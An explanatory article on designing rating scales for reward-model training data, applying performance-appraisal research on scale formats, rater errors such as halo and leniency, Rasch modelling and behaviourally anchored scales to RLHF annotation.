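# Designing rating scales for reward data: what performance appraisal research can teach

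## Rating scales in workplaces and in reward data

A rating scale is an ordered set of scores from which a rater picks one to judge a single quality of a person's work or a language model's answer. Employers have used such scales on appraisal forms for about a century. Developers of language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now use them too. They collect reward data, which are scores for a model's answers or judgements about which of two answers is better, and use them to train the model towards the kind of answer that raters favour.

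Psychologists have studied workplace rating scales for about as long as the scales have existed. *Performance appraisal and performance management* (2017), a review of 100 years of their research, covers eight areas, including scale formats, rater training and the purpose of a rating. People who write guidelines for reward data also have to decide how many points a scale should have, what words to put beside them, and how many qualities to score separately.

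### The supervisor's form

To design an appraisal form, someone analyzes the job and decides which qualities matter, such as quality of work, planning and leadership. Each becomes a dimension, which the supervisor rates separately on its own scale. At the end of the review period, the supervisor thinks back over the employee's work and marks a point on every scale. The employer uses the marks to reward good performers and identify people who need training.

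The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), an American review of appraisal and merit pay, argues that people measure performance and scales only help them do it. The rater and the form therefore make up one instrument. A better form can make human judgement less prone to error, but it cannot replace that judgement.

The earliest appraisal forms used graphic scales, lines that the supervisor could mark at any point. Decades of studies found these ratings unreliable, too generous and bunched together, and many researchers blamed the forms for giving so little guidance on what the points meant. One remedy was to write better anchors, the words attached to points on the scale. Smith and Kendall took this furthest in 1963 with the behaviourally anchored rating scale (BARS), which illustrates its points with concrete examples of behaviour supplied by people who know the job.

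Only part of the research on performance appraisal is about scales, because interest in the rating form did not last. By the late 1970s leading researchers thought the search for rating errors had reached diminishing returns, and they turned to how raters take in and remember what they see. By about 1990 others were arguing that the organisation around the rater also matters a great deal.

### From a rating to a trained model

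The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2026) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's question. Second, people called annotators rate or compare a sample of model answers, and the developers train another model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Third, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores each one without an annotator needing to see it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

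What the reward model learns depends on what the annotators gave. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, worked from scores. Their annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out five numbers, and training shrinks the squared gap between those numbers and the annotators' scores. For a single reward, the team added up the five with weights. One version, which they tuned for a benchmark of reward models, used these:

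reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

With the other scores equal, then, a wordier answer earned less.

Comparisons need a different calculation. The standard choice, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a reward r and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

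If two answers have equal rewards, each has a one-half probability of being preferred. If the gap is 2, the answer with the higher reward has a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the answers that annotators preferred are the more likely winners. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt would change nothing. As Wang and colleagues point out, such rewards therefore allow comparisons only between answers to the same prompt. A model trained on 0 to 4 scores can also be used to compare answers to different prompts.

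Some developers leave out parts of this chain. They can replace the annotators with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to do the rating, and they can skip the reward model by training the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) did both, as they report in *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report on a family of open Swiss models. They had 24 models answer the same prompts, and a judge scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, one dimension at a time. For each score, they averaged the five possible digits, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, instead of taking the single digit it produced. Equal odds on 4 and 5 would therefore give 4.5. They then averaged the four dimensions and paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. They trained the larger of the two Apertus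 models on nearly 246,000 such pairs.

### Six formats

A numeric scale has only numbers, or numbers with a word at each end. It is the simplest format and is still in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) includes a prompt that lists six criteria, from usefulness to specificity, and requires an LLM judge to give one number from 1 to 10, without defining what a 4 or a 7 means.

Labeling the points on a scale with adjectives gives raters a little more guidance. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses five adjectives, from "very poor" to "excellent". In its runs on a ten-point scale, each adjective covers two points, so 7 and 8 are both "good". The rater must still decide what a good answer looks like. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies the same problem with criteria such as "helpful" and "honest", since annotators may share the same values and still disagree about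 what the words mean. A behaviorally anchored rating scale (BARS) is meant to reduce this ambiguity by describing conduct.

In a graded comparison, the rater picks the better of two answers and marks how much better it is. The size of the preference can matter as much as which answer is preferred. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The "slightly better" ratings were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

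Sliders offer very fine steps. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 participants rate answers on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that one score would not influence the next. They chose the slider because it invites subjective judgement, records how strong a preference is, and produces scores that can later be turned into a ranking, whereas a ranking can't be turned into scores. They accept that this makes one person's scores noisier and scores from different people less comparable. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses the margins between the dataset's scores and every possible pairing of answers, and *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the ratings to tune models to individual users.

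A rubric is the written criteria and scale description that a rater receives, whether the rater is a person or a model. In *Play Favorites*, for example, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) gave the same rubric to trained annotators and nine LLM judges.

| Format | What the rater gets | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric scale | A rating from 1 to 10, no point described | *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* |
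| Adjective scale | 1 very poor, 2 poor, 3 neutral, 4 good, 5 excellent | *Judging the Judges* |
| BARS item | Help-desk clerk, finding the fault. 5: asks what the customer has already tried before proposing a fix. 3: works through the standard checklist. 1: tells the customer to ring back without asking about the fault | Invented for illustration |
| Graded comparison | A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
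| Slider | A line from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as 1 to 100 | Kirk and colleagues |
| Rubric for an LLM judge | Helpfulness: 1 severely incorrect, 2 partially incorrect, 3 correct, 4 highly informative, 5 outstandingly helpful, each with a line of explanation | Xu and colleagues |

The boundaries between types of scale are loose. The honesty rubric in the Apertus work comes close to a BARS because its anchors describe what an answer does. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, a confident answer with major errors gets 2, and both "I don't know" and a confident answer with minor errors get 3. That ordering is a decision about how a model ought to behave, made entirely through the anchors.

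### A published scale for human annotators

Detailed wording for human annotators is hard to find. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of such data. HelpSteer2 dates from 2024. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which also has published guidelines. These move the helpfulness scale from 0–4 to 1–5 and add a short label to each point.

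| 2024 score | 2024 anchor, condensed | 2025 score and label | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "extremely helpful and completely aligned with the spirit" of the request | 5, perfectly helpful | Adds accuracy and no unnecessary information; where the model should not comply, a helpful answer explains why |
| 3 | Mostly helpful, "still some room for improvement" | 4, mostly helpful | None of substance |
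| 2 | Partially helpful but "misses the overall goal" in some way | 3, partially helpful | None of substance |
| 1 | "borderline unhelpful", yet usable in a small way | 2, slightly helpful | Now "borderline helpful" |
| 0 | "not useful or helpful at all" | 1, not helpful | None of substance |

These descriptions are longer than adjectives but not much more concrete. "Room for improvement" gives an annotator about as much guidance as "good". The correctness scale in the same guidelines is more concrete. A response rated 3 may lack a small amount of information but must not contain anything misleading or made up, which an annotator can check.

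Much of the concrete guidance is in scored examples rather than in the anchors. In one HelpSteer2 example, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph on a pop song contains religious comments. The reply "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and a full sentence with the same content gets 3, although both get 4 for correctness. The published example includes no explanation, but the likely reason is that the prompt asked for one word.

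The 2025 annotators also compared the two answers on a six-step scale with no option for a tie. The guidelines link each verdict to the difference between the two helpfulness scores, which must be at most 1 point for "slightly better", 1 or 2 points for "better", and at least 2 points for "much better". The anchors of the helpfulness scale therefore affect the comparisons too.

### Supervisors and annotators

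A supervisor rates months of work from memory. Research reviewed by the National Research Council suggests that supervisors turn what they see into impressions of general traits, such as maturity or competence, and remember those. When the form asks about behaviour, they may reconstruct it from those impressions. The supervisor also must keep working with the person, and may need that person's goodwill after giving a low mark.

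An annotator has the text on the screen and will never meet whoever or whatever produced it. The work is often quick. In the PRISM study Kirk and colleagues gathered 68,371 scores, about 45 per participant, in sessions that averaged 70 minutes and included a survey and the conversations themselves. The pay was £9 an hour. (HelpSteer3 annotators had a slower job, with written reasons to give and web searches to make.)

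Other people check annotators' work and can discard it. For HelpSteer2, the contractor Scale AI supplied about 1,000 annotators, put every annotation through at least two human reviews and removed the work of people it deemed "untrusted". Scale AI and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations. Spiliopoulou and colleagues included deliberately damaged answers as a test and removed annotators who repeatedly failed these checks. They also compared the annotators' scores with those of a more expert team on 210 answers and found 91% accuracy on average. Appraisal researchers have rarely had such direct standards to check ratings against.

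Annotators' ratings may also depend on where they work. In HelpSteer3, annotators at the contractor Scale AI mostly gave clear preferences, while ratings from another contractor, Translated, clustered around near-ties. Wang and colleagues suspect that one contractor may have trained its annotators to give clear preferences, but they add that Translated's prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less.

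### What the evidence has to settle

Given those differences, findings about a supervisor's memory or the awkwardness of marking down a colleague have no obvious bearing on reward data, where a stranger rates two answers that are both in view. Findings about how people use undefined numbers are more likely to carry over. Halo, the pull of an overall impression on separate scores, may or may not carry over. In the Apertus data, the judge's scores on the four dimensions correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92. That could be halo in a machine judge, or the stronger of the 24 models could have been better on all four dimensions.

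It is also an open question whether the wording of anchors affects the trained model at all. A standard reward model receives a prompt, an answer and the annotators' verdict, but not the anchors, so changing "borderline unhelpful" to "borderline helpful" can matter only if it changes the scores people give. Later steps may then erase that difference. Lambert notes that developers who collect comparisons on an eight-point scale have often reduced them to better or worse before training. In the Apertus pairs, 87% of the chosen answers scored 4.9 or more and 97% of the rejected ones scored below 2, so few of these answers scored near the middle anchors.

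Some models read the rubric directly. An LLM judge has it in its prompt, and Wang and colleagues also trained reward models that receive the annotation guidelines as text and predict scores from them. Even then, the language model being trained learns only from the resulting scores or preferences, not from the rubric. Lambert lists as an open question whether models end up behaving as the instructions to annotators specify, and adds that outsiders cannot measure this while companies keep those instructions private.

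## How rater errors pass into a reward model

Reward-model training treats annotators' scores and verdicts as correct, even when they are mistaken. Some mistakes cancel out in the calculation and do no harm. Others add noise, which more data will reduce, and a few consistently favour the worse answer. To tell these apart, a developer has to know what kind of error a rater makes and which rater scored which answer.

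### The errors

Let s be the score a rater records and t the true score, meaning the score the answer deserves. A rater is lenient if s − t averages above zero over many answers, and severe if it averages below zero. A rater who gives 4, 3 and 5 to answers that deserve 3, 2 and 4 is lenient by one point.

Central tendency is a reluctance to use the ends of the scale. On a five-point scale, a rater with this tendency might give 4 to an answer that deserves 5, and 2 to one that deserves 1. These errors average zero, so a check for leniency would miss them. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) distinguishes central tendency from range restriction, in which scores bunch together anywhere on the scale. A rater who gives nearly everything a 4 or a 5 restricts the range but still uses the top of the scale.

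Halo can appear only when a rater scores several dimensions of the same item. The rater fails to distinguish qualities that could vary independently, so the scores end up closer together than the item deserves. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) lists three possible causes. The rater may form a general impression that affects every score, let one striking feature such as neat handwriting dominate the scores, or not understand how the criteria differ.

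Saal and colleagues also report Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 distinction between strong and weak halo. In the strong form, an overall impression changes a judgement that the rater had enough information to make independently. In the weak form, the impression influences the judgement only where the evidence is ambiguous. An annotator shows the strong form if they look up a date, find it wrong and still give a charming answer full marks for correctness. They show the weak form if they cannot check the date and assume it is right because the answer is well written. Better access to facts might help with the weak form but not with the strong one.

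### Halo error and real correlation

Correlated scores, like those of the Apertus judge, may partly reflect qualities that really go together. Psychologists call this real correlation "true halo" and the correlation that raters add "illusory halo" or "halo error". Ratings contain both unless the qualities are truly independent.

Eckes and Jin describe two designs that try to separate halo error from real correlation between dimensions. In the first, a researcher compares ordinary ratings with those of experts and treats any extra correlation in the ordinary ratings as halo error. But experts cost money and may also show some halo error. The second design assigns each dimension to a different rater, so that no single person's impression of an item can link its scores.

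The real correlation between dimensions is a poor guide to the correlation in raters' scores. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotaped performances in which the real correlation varied widely. This variation had only a small effect on the correlation in their ratings, and only extreme differences had a reliable effect. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relationship between the real correlation and the amount of halo error.

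Some studies found "negative halo", where the dimensions correlated less in the ratings than in the true scores. Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990) studied this with a causal model of halo in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*. Careless scoring can produce negative halo because random scatter lowers correlations, sometimes by more than a general impression raises them. A rater can therefore be strongly affected by halo and still appear free of it.

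According to *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* (Balzer and Sulsky, 1992), appraisal researchers still had no agreed definition of halo. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed that applied researchers stop using halo indices as outcome measures, because nobody had managed to separate the real part of halo from the error.

### Why studies of the same error disagreed

Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles published in three psychology journals between 1975 and 1977. They found four ways to measure halo, three for leniency, four for central tendency or range restriction, and five for agreement between raters. Researchers used the same word for measures that can move in opposite directions.

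Two of the halo measures can disagree. One is the correlation between dimensions across employees, and the other is the spread of a single employee's scores across dimensions. Suppose a supervisor gives three employees 5, 4 and 3 for leadership and 3, 2 and 1 for planning. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, which suggests the maximum possible halo, but each employee's two scores are two points apart, which suggests rather little. The supervisor may have ranked everyone on a single impression and scored planning more harshly.

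The most popular measure of leniency has a similar problem. It compares the average rating with the midpoint of the scale, so if half the raters are very generous and half very strict, their ratings can average out at the midpoint and the measure shows no leniency. A test for differences between raters would detect this. The midpoint is also a strange standard because, as Saal and colleagues point out, employers select and train people so that average performance will be above it. A good language model should likewise score above 3 out of 5 even when no rater is generous. A high average can also come from the scale itself, if it offers four negative anchors and only one positive one.

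The choice of measure can decide which scale wins a comparison. Downey, Lahey and Saal had police sergeants rate their subordinates on graphic scales and on mixed standard scales. (A mixed standard scale presents descriptions of good, average and poor performance in jumbled order, and the rater marks whether the person is better than, equal to or worse than each.) Some of the results that Saal and colleagues report from the study were:

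| Quality | Measure | Better format |
|---|---|---|
| Halo | Correlations between dimensions | Graphic |
| Halo | Spread of each person's scores across dimensions | Mixed standard |
| Leniency | Average rating | Mixed standard |
| Leniency | Skew of the ratings | Graphic |
| Central tendency | Average rating | Graphic |
| Agreement | Correlations between raters | Graphic |
| Agreement | Raters favouring different people | Mixed standard |

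An average rating near the midpoint counts as a lack of leniency but also as a sign of central tendency, so the format whose average is closer to the midpoint does better on leniency and worse on central tendency. A study that reported only one measure per error could have favoured either format, depending on which measures it chose.

These measures describe patterns in the ratings but don't compare the ratings with true scores, so a set of ratings can do well on all of them and still be wrong.

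### Four parts of accuracy

If true scores are available, there is a more direct approach. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that preceded a journal article of 1955, took apart the error of a judge who predicts how other people will answer a questionnaire. The same algebra works for a rater who scores several answers on several dimensions. Averaged over all the scores, it gives:

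average of (s − t)² = elevation + differential elevation + stereotype accuracy + differential accuracy

All four terms measure error, despite the names of the last two, so smaller is better.

- **Elevation** is the squared difference between the rater's overall average and the true overall average. This is leniency or severity.
- **Differential elevation** is error in judging how good each answer is overall compared with the other answers.
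- **Stereotype accuracy** is error in judging which dimensions run high or low for answers in general.
- **Differential accuracy** is the error left over, in judging each answer's own pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

An invented example shows how the components add up. Answer A deserves 2 for correctness and 4 for clarity, and answer B deserves 4 for correctness and 2 for clarity. A rater gives A 4 on both scales and B 3 on both. The errors are +2 and 0 for A, and −1 and +1 for B, so the average squared error is 1.5. Elevation accounts for 0.25 of this, since the scores are half a point too high on average. Differential elevation accounts for another 0.25, because the rater scores A higher overall when the two answers are equally good. Stereotype accuracy adds nothing. The remaining 1.0 is differential accuracy, because the rater missed that A is the clearer answer and B the more correct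 one.

The division is useful for reward data because only some of the parts can change which answer scores higher. When one rater scores two answers, errors in elevation and in the general level of a dimension add the same amount to both scores. These errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, but errors in differential elevation and differential accuracy remain. A rater with a large total error may therefore compare answers better than a rater with a smaller one. *Relationship between observational accuracy and accuracy in evaluating performance*, for example, applies the four parts to performance ratings that 44 undergraduates gave four videotaped lecturers.

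Cronbach's algebra also shows that central tendency can be a sensible response to uncertainty. Leave aside differences in the average, and suppose that true scores have a standard deviation σ_t, the rater's scores have a standard deviation σ_s, and the two correlate at r. The average squared error is then:

σ_s² + σ_t² − 2r σ_s σ_t

This is smallest when σ_s = r σ_t. Cronbach's example is a teacher who estimates pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of about 16. If the estimates correlate with the real IQs at 0.4, they should have a standard deviation of about 6.4, which gives an average squared error of 215. If the teacher instead spreads them as widely as the real IQs, with the same correlation, the error is 307, which is worse than the 256 from calling every pupil average. But shrinking the estimates towards the middle does not change their order, so it does not improve comparisons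 between pupils. On a scale with few points it may make comparisons worse, because answers that deserve different scores end up with the same one.

The report also explains how a mistaken belief about which traits go together reduces accuracy. A judge might predict one trait perfectly and believe that a second trait always matches it, when the two are in fact unrelated. If both traits have the same spread, copying the first prediction onto the second produces twice the squared error of predicting the average for everyone. The belief helps when it is true. Cronbach cites data from Crow, in which judges predicted two scores on a patient's vocabulary test and tended to expect the scores to go together. For patients who fitted this expectation, judges who did well on one prediction tended to do well on the other, but for two of the ten patients, judges who did well on one tended to do badly on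 the other. Similarly, an annotator who assumes that well-written answers are correct will misjudge the fluent but wrong answers that annotation ought to catch.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Real reward data rarely comes with true scores. The many-facet Rasch model is a way of estimating the quality of an item and the severity of the raters at the same time, from the ratings alone. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, built it by adding judges to a model of test answers by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For a rating scale it has this form:

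log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = item quality − dimension difficulty − rater severity − threshold k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of the higher score against the lower one, measured in logits. A value of 0 means the two scores are equally likely, and a value of 1 means the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely.

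The developer wants to know item quality, and higher quality makes every step up the scale more likely. Dimension difficulty is higher for dimensions on which good marks are hard to get from any rater. Rater severity is higher for stricter raters, but only relative to the rest of the panel, because analysts usually set its average to zero. A panel in which everyone is equally lenient will therefore look normal.

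Threshold k is the height of the step from score k − 1 to score k. On a scale that works as intended, each step is higher than the one before. When the thresholds are out of order, some middle score is never the most likely choice for any item, and raters are probably not using the points as the designer intended. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted the model to ratings of hate speech in social media comments by nine language models. The thresholds for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order. The language models still agreed well with one another on violence, so checking agreement would not have exposed the problem.

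Linacre and colleagues tried the model on an exam for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen judges scored 287 candidates on 15 tasks from 0 to 3. Each candidate had three judges, who scored five tasks each. The judges were thoroughly trained but still differed clearly in severity, from 0.51 logits for the strictest to −0.35 for the most lenient. For the same work, the odds of getting a 3 rather than a 2 were about 2.4 times as high with the most lenient judge as with the strictest.

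One candidate had a total of 33 points and another had 25, so a pass mark of 30 would have separated them. After adjustment for the severity of their judges, their abilities were 0.41 and 0.43 logits, with a standard error of about 0.27, so they were effectively tied. Most candidates moved much less, and the rankings by raw total and by adjusted ability correlated at 0.976. Each candidate had 15 scores from three judges, which had already averaged out much of the difference in severity. An answer in a reward dataset may get far fewer scores.

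The adjustment requires overlap in the tasks that judges mark, because if one judge marks only the first task and another only the second, nobody can distinguish a hard task from a strict judge. Linacre and colleagues rotated the judges through the tasks and varied the combinations of three judges. This connected all the scores even though only one judge marked each piece of work.

This basic model has no term for halo. Part of a general impression's effect on an answer's score is absorbed into the answer's estimated quality, and the rest appears as a gap between the actual score and the one the model predicts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses such gaps to identify summaries that people or LLM judges find hard to rate, but a gap can have many causes besides halo.

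Eckes and Jin tried a version that does test for halo by allowing for a second group of raters, who treat all dimensions as equally difficult and use the same thresholds for each. They applied it to two sets of German essays, one scored by 18 raters and the other by 12, and flagged three possible halo raters, all in the smaller panel. This is weak evidence, because the extended model fitted the data no better than the basic one. The method also works only if the dimensions differ in difficulty, since otherwise raters with and without halo would produce much the same scores.

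### What the two objectives learn

A reward model trained by regression on scores, like HelpSteer2's, reduces the squared gap between its reward r and the recorded score s:

loss = (r − s)²

If a reward model cannot distinguish between the answers in a group, it minimizes its loss by giving them all the average of their scores. Its input does not identify the rater, so the average includes scores from strict and lenient raters alike.

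For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model in compact form is P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). When the annotator preferred A, Lambert gives the loss as:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

This loss is 0.69 if the rewards are equal, 0.13 if A is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if A is behind by 2, so it heavily penalizes a model that confidently contradicts the annotator. If a fraction p of annotators prefers A, the best-fitting difference in rewards is log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 2.2 when 90% prefer A and 1.1 when 75% do. Random mistakes by annotators bring p closer to one half and shrink the difference. Its sign changes only if mistakes lead annotators to choose the worse answer more than half the time.

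### Severity with one rater and with several

Suppose A deserves a 4 and B a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. A strict rater takes one point off every score, and a lenient rater adds one.

| Who rates | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater scores both | 3 | 2 | A ahead by 1 |
| Lenient rater scores both | 5 | 4 | A ahead by 1 |
| Strict rater scores A, lenient rater scores B | 3 | 4 | B ahead by 1 |
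| Someone lenient by two points scores both | 5 | 5 | Tie |

In the first two rows, the rater's constant drops out:

(t_A + c) − (t_B + c) = t_A − t_B

The result holds only if the same rater judges both answers, the shift c is the same for both, and the scale has enough room for the shifted scores. Comparisons meet the first condition because one annotator sees both answers. The Apertus pairs also met it, because a single judge had scored every answer.

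When different raters score the two answers, the recorded difference also includes the difference between the raters' shifts. The order reverses whenever the worse answer's rater is more generous than the other by a margin larger than the true gap, as in the third row, where the raters differ by two points and the answers by one. The effect on the reward model depends on how the developer assigns answers to raters. If half the raters are strict, half are lenient and each answer goes to one of them at random, a quarter of such pairs will be reversed. A Bradley–Terry model trained on them would still put A ahead by about 1.1, a smaller gap than it would have learned from consistent scoring. A regression model would learn the right gap on average, given enough similar answers.

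Differences in strictness between raters are more dangerous when raters are assigned according to something that appears in the reward model's input. If a strict team scores all the medical questions, the reward model will learn to give medical answers less reward, which does little harm as long as training only compares answers to the same question. But if the strict team scores one language model's answers and a lenient team scores another's, the reward model can learn to penalise the first model's style. Collecting more ratings with the same assignment would reinforce this error.

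In the last row of the table, the rater would have given A a 6 and B a 5, but the scale ends at 5, so both receive a 5. On a single dimension, this cap can erase the difference between two scores but cannot reverse their order. It can reverse the order of totals, though. Suppose A deserves 5 for correctness and 2 for clarity, a total of 7, while B deserves 3 for each, a total of 6. The same rater, lenient by two points, gives A a 5 and a 4, and B two 5s. B now wins by 10 to 9 because the cap erased A's two-point lead in correctness.

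Scores get squeezed near the top of a scale even if no rater reaches the limit. In the Rasch model, a rater's severity is constant in logits, but its effect in points varies along the scale. Suppose a five-point scale has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the dimension has a difficulty of 0, and two answers have qualities of 1 and 4. A rater with a severity of 0 gives them 3.87 and 4.92 on average, a gap of 1.05. A rater who is one logit stricter gives them 3.00 and 4.79, a gap of 1.79. The order of the answers stays the same, but a regression model would learn a much smaller difference from the more lenient rater. In data like the Apertus pairs, where most of the chosen answers scored at least 4.9, there may be little difference left between the top scores for a model to learn from.

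### Halo within a single rater

Having one person score both answers does not protect against halo, because the overall impression can differ from one answer to the other. Suppose that what a rater records for correctness is half true correctness and half overall impression:

recorded score = ½ × true score + ½ × impression

Answer A is fluent and confident but mostly wrong. Its true score for correctness is 1, and its impression score is 3. Answer B is clumsy but a little more correct, with a true score of 2 and an impression score of 1.

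A: ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

B: ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5

Answer A is less correct but now has the higher score for correctness. Constant severity would lower both scores equally, so A would stay ahead. A regression model trained on such scores would learn to prefer A, and so would a Bradley–Terry model if the rater chose between the answers on the same basis.

Halo can reverse the order only if the less correct answer makes the better impression. When impression and correctness favor the same answer, halo preserves the order and can widen the gap. A reversal also requires enough weight on impression. If that weight is w and true correctness gets the remaining 1 − w, the order here reverses once w exceeds one third, because A leads by two points on impression and trails by one on correctness. The calculation also assumes that the weights are the same for both answers and that the scale allows half points.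 On a whole-number scale, B's 1.5 would have to be recorded as a 1 or a 2, and a 2 would produce a tie.

Some evidence supports the idea that a general impression feeds into the separate scores. Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994), in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, cite an earlier comparison of the three explanations of halo that Eckes and Jin list, in which general impression best accounted for the observed halo. They also cite a suggestion that the type of halo may vary with the rating context. The equal weights of one half in the example were chosen only for convenience.

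The formula has a further consequence for developers who combine several dimensions into one reward. Suppose the impression comes entirely from clarity, which the rater scores accurately, and the developer adds correctness and clarity with equal weights. Half of the recorded correctness score is really clarity, so the sum becomes:

½ × correctness + 1½ × clarity

With halo, clarity counts three times as much as correctness, although the developer's formula weights them equally. An answer that deserves 4 for correctness and 1 for clarity should beat one that deserves 1 and 3, by 5 to 4, but with halo it loses by 3.5 to 5.

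Adding annotators helps only if their impressions differ. If some like long answers and others like short ones, these preferences may roughly cancel out. If most like confident prose, the average will keep that preference no matter how many annotators are added. Eckes and Jin note that this problem can persist even when each rater scores only one dimension, because the same feature of an answer can sway all of them. If three out of four annotators chose answer A over answer B for its fluency, a Bradley–Terry model would give A a reward about 1.1 higher, and a larger sample from the same pool would make that estimate more precise.

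## Laboratory experiments on scale formats and anchor wording

A developer who wants fewer of these errors can look for better raters, train existing raters, or change the form they fill in. Before 1980, most research on performance appraisal focused on the form. The best-known product of that research is the behaviourally anchored rating scale (BARS). Smith and Kendall designed it because raters who had seen much the same behaviour often judged it differently, and they wanted to settle what counted as good and bad work before the rating began.

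### How to build a BARS

Byerly (2021), in *Will the Number of Behavioral Anchors Increase Rater Accuracy in Performance Evaluations?*, describes the procedure in five steps:

1. People who know the job describe incidents in which someone did it especially well or badly.
2. The designers sort the incidents into a small number of dimensions and define each dimension.
3. A second group of experts assigns each incident to the dimension it fits best. The designers drop the incidents on which this group disagrees.
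4. The same group rates how effective the behaviour in each surviving incident is, say from 1 to 7. The mean rating gives the incident its place on the scale. The designers drop incidents whose ratings scatter too widely, which on a seven-point scale usually means a standard deviation above 1.50.
5. The designers pick some of the survivors as anchors.

Psychologists call the third step retranslation because it resembles checking a translation by having someone else translate it back. If the designers filed an incident under "finding the fault" but the experts file it under "courtesy", keeping it would blur the two dimensions. Retranslation therefore addresses one of the causes of halo that Eckes and Jin list, which is that raters don't understand how the criteria differ.

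An invented example for a help-desk clerk shows how the fourth step works. Eight experts rate the incident "asks what the customer has already tried before proposing a fix" at 6, 7, 6, 5, 6, 7, 6 and 5. The mean is 6.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.8, so the incident can go beside the 6 on the scale. They rate "puts the customer on hold to read the manual" at 1, 6, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4 and 4. The mean is 4.0, but the standard deviation of 2.0 is too large for the incident to be used. Some experts presumably thought the clerk was being careful and others thought the clerk was being slow, and supervisors using the scale would have disagreed in the same way.

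Incidents near the middle of the scale often fail like this. Byerly cites two explanations from Hauenstein and colleagues. People who are asked for notable incidents tend to supply extreme ones, and experts agree less about average behaviour. The arithmetic of the cut-off makes matters worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings with a mean of m cannot have a standard deviation larger than:

√((7 − m)(m − 1))

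At a mean rating of 4, the standard deviation of the experts' ratings can reach 3.0, well above the 1.5 cutoff, so an incident can fail. At a mean above 6.6 or below 1.4, it can't reach 1.5, so an incident passes however much the experts disagree. A finished BARS can therefore have clear anchors at the ends and none in the middle, which makes it hard for an annotator to score two passable answers.

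The procedure is also slow. The National Research Council mentions one project that collected more than 3,000 incidents to describe the work of military officers. Smith and Kendall thought the effort would improve what raters noticed as well as the scores they gave, and stressed that raters should record the behaviour they observed. An experiment in which raters only use a finished scale tests part of this idea.

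### What the format comparisons found

Burnaska and Hollmann (1974), in *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases*, separated the effects of a BARS's dimensions from those of its anchors. Thirty graduate students rated three professors who had taught them in their first year. One format was a full BARS, the second had the same dimensions without the behavioural anchors, and the third had dimensions that the researchers had chosen in advance. Leniency and one form of halo appeared in all three formats. There was some evidence that the BARS dimensions reduced leniency and made the ratings reflect more of the differences between the professors. Since the second format also had those dimensions, the gain seems to have come from working out what to rate, and the anchors added little that the study could detect.

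A larger comparison looks better for BARS. The National Research Council reports that Campbell and colleagues had store managers and assistant managers rate 537 department managers in the same company using two methods. One was a BARS. The other listed the behaviours separately and asked how often the department manager showed each, and the researchers averaged the answers for each dimension. The BARS ratings showed less halo and less leniency. However, the raters had helped to develop the scales, and both methods used the same dimensions, so the study again compared ways of presenting the same material.

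In Borman's 1978 laboratory study, raters used a BARS to rate videotaped managers and recruiters performing at different levels. A panel of experts had already scored the performances, and these scores served as true scores. The raters' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 for the managers and 0.64 for the recruiters. Those correlations are high for performance ratings, but the conditions were unusually favorable, since the scales were carefully made and every rater saw the same short performances. We can't tell from these results how well the same raters would have done with plain numbers.

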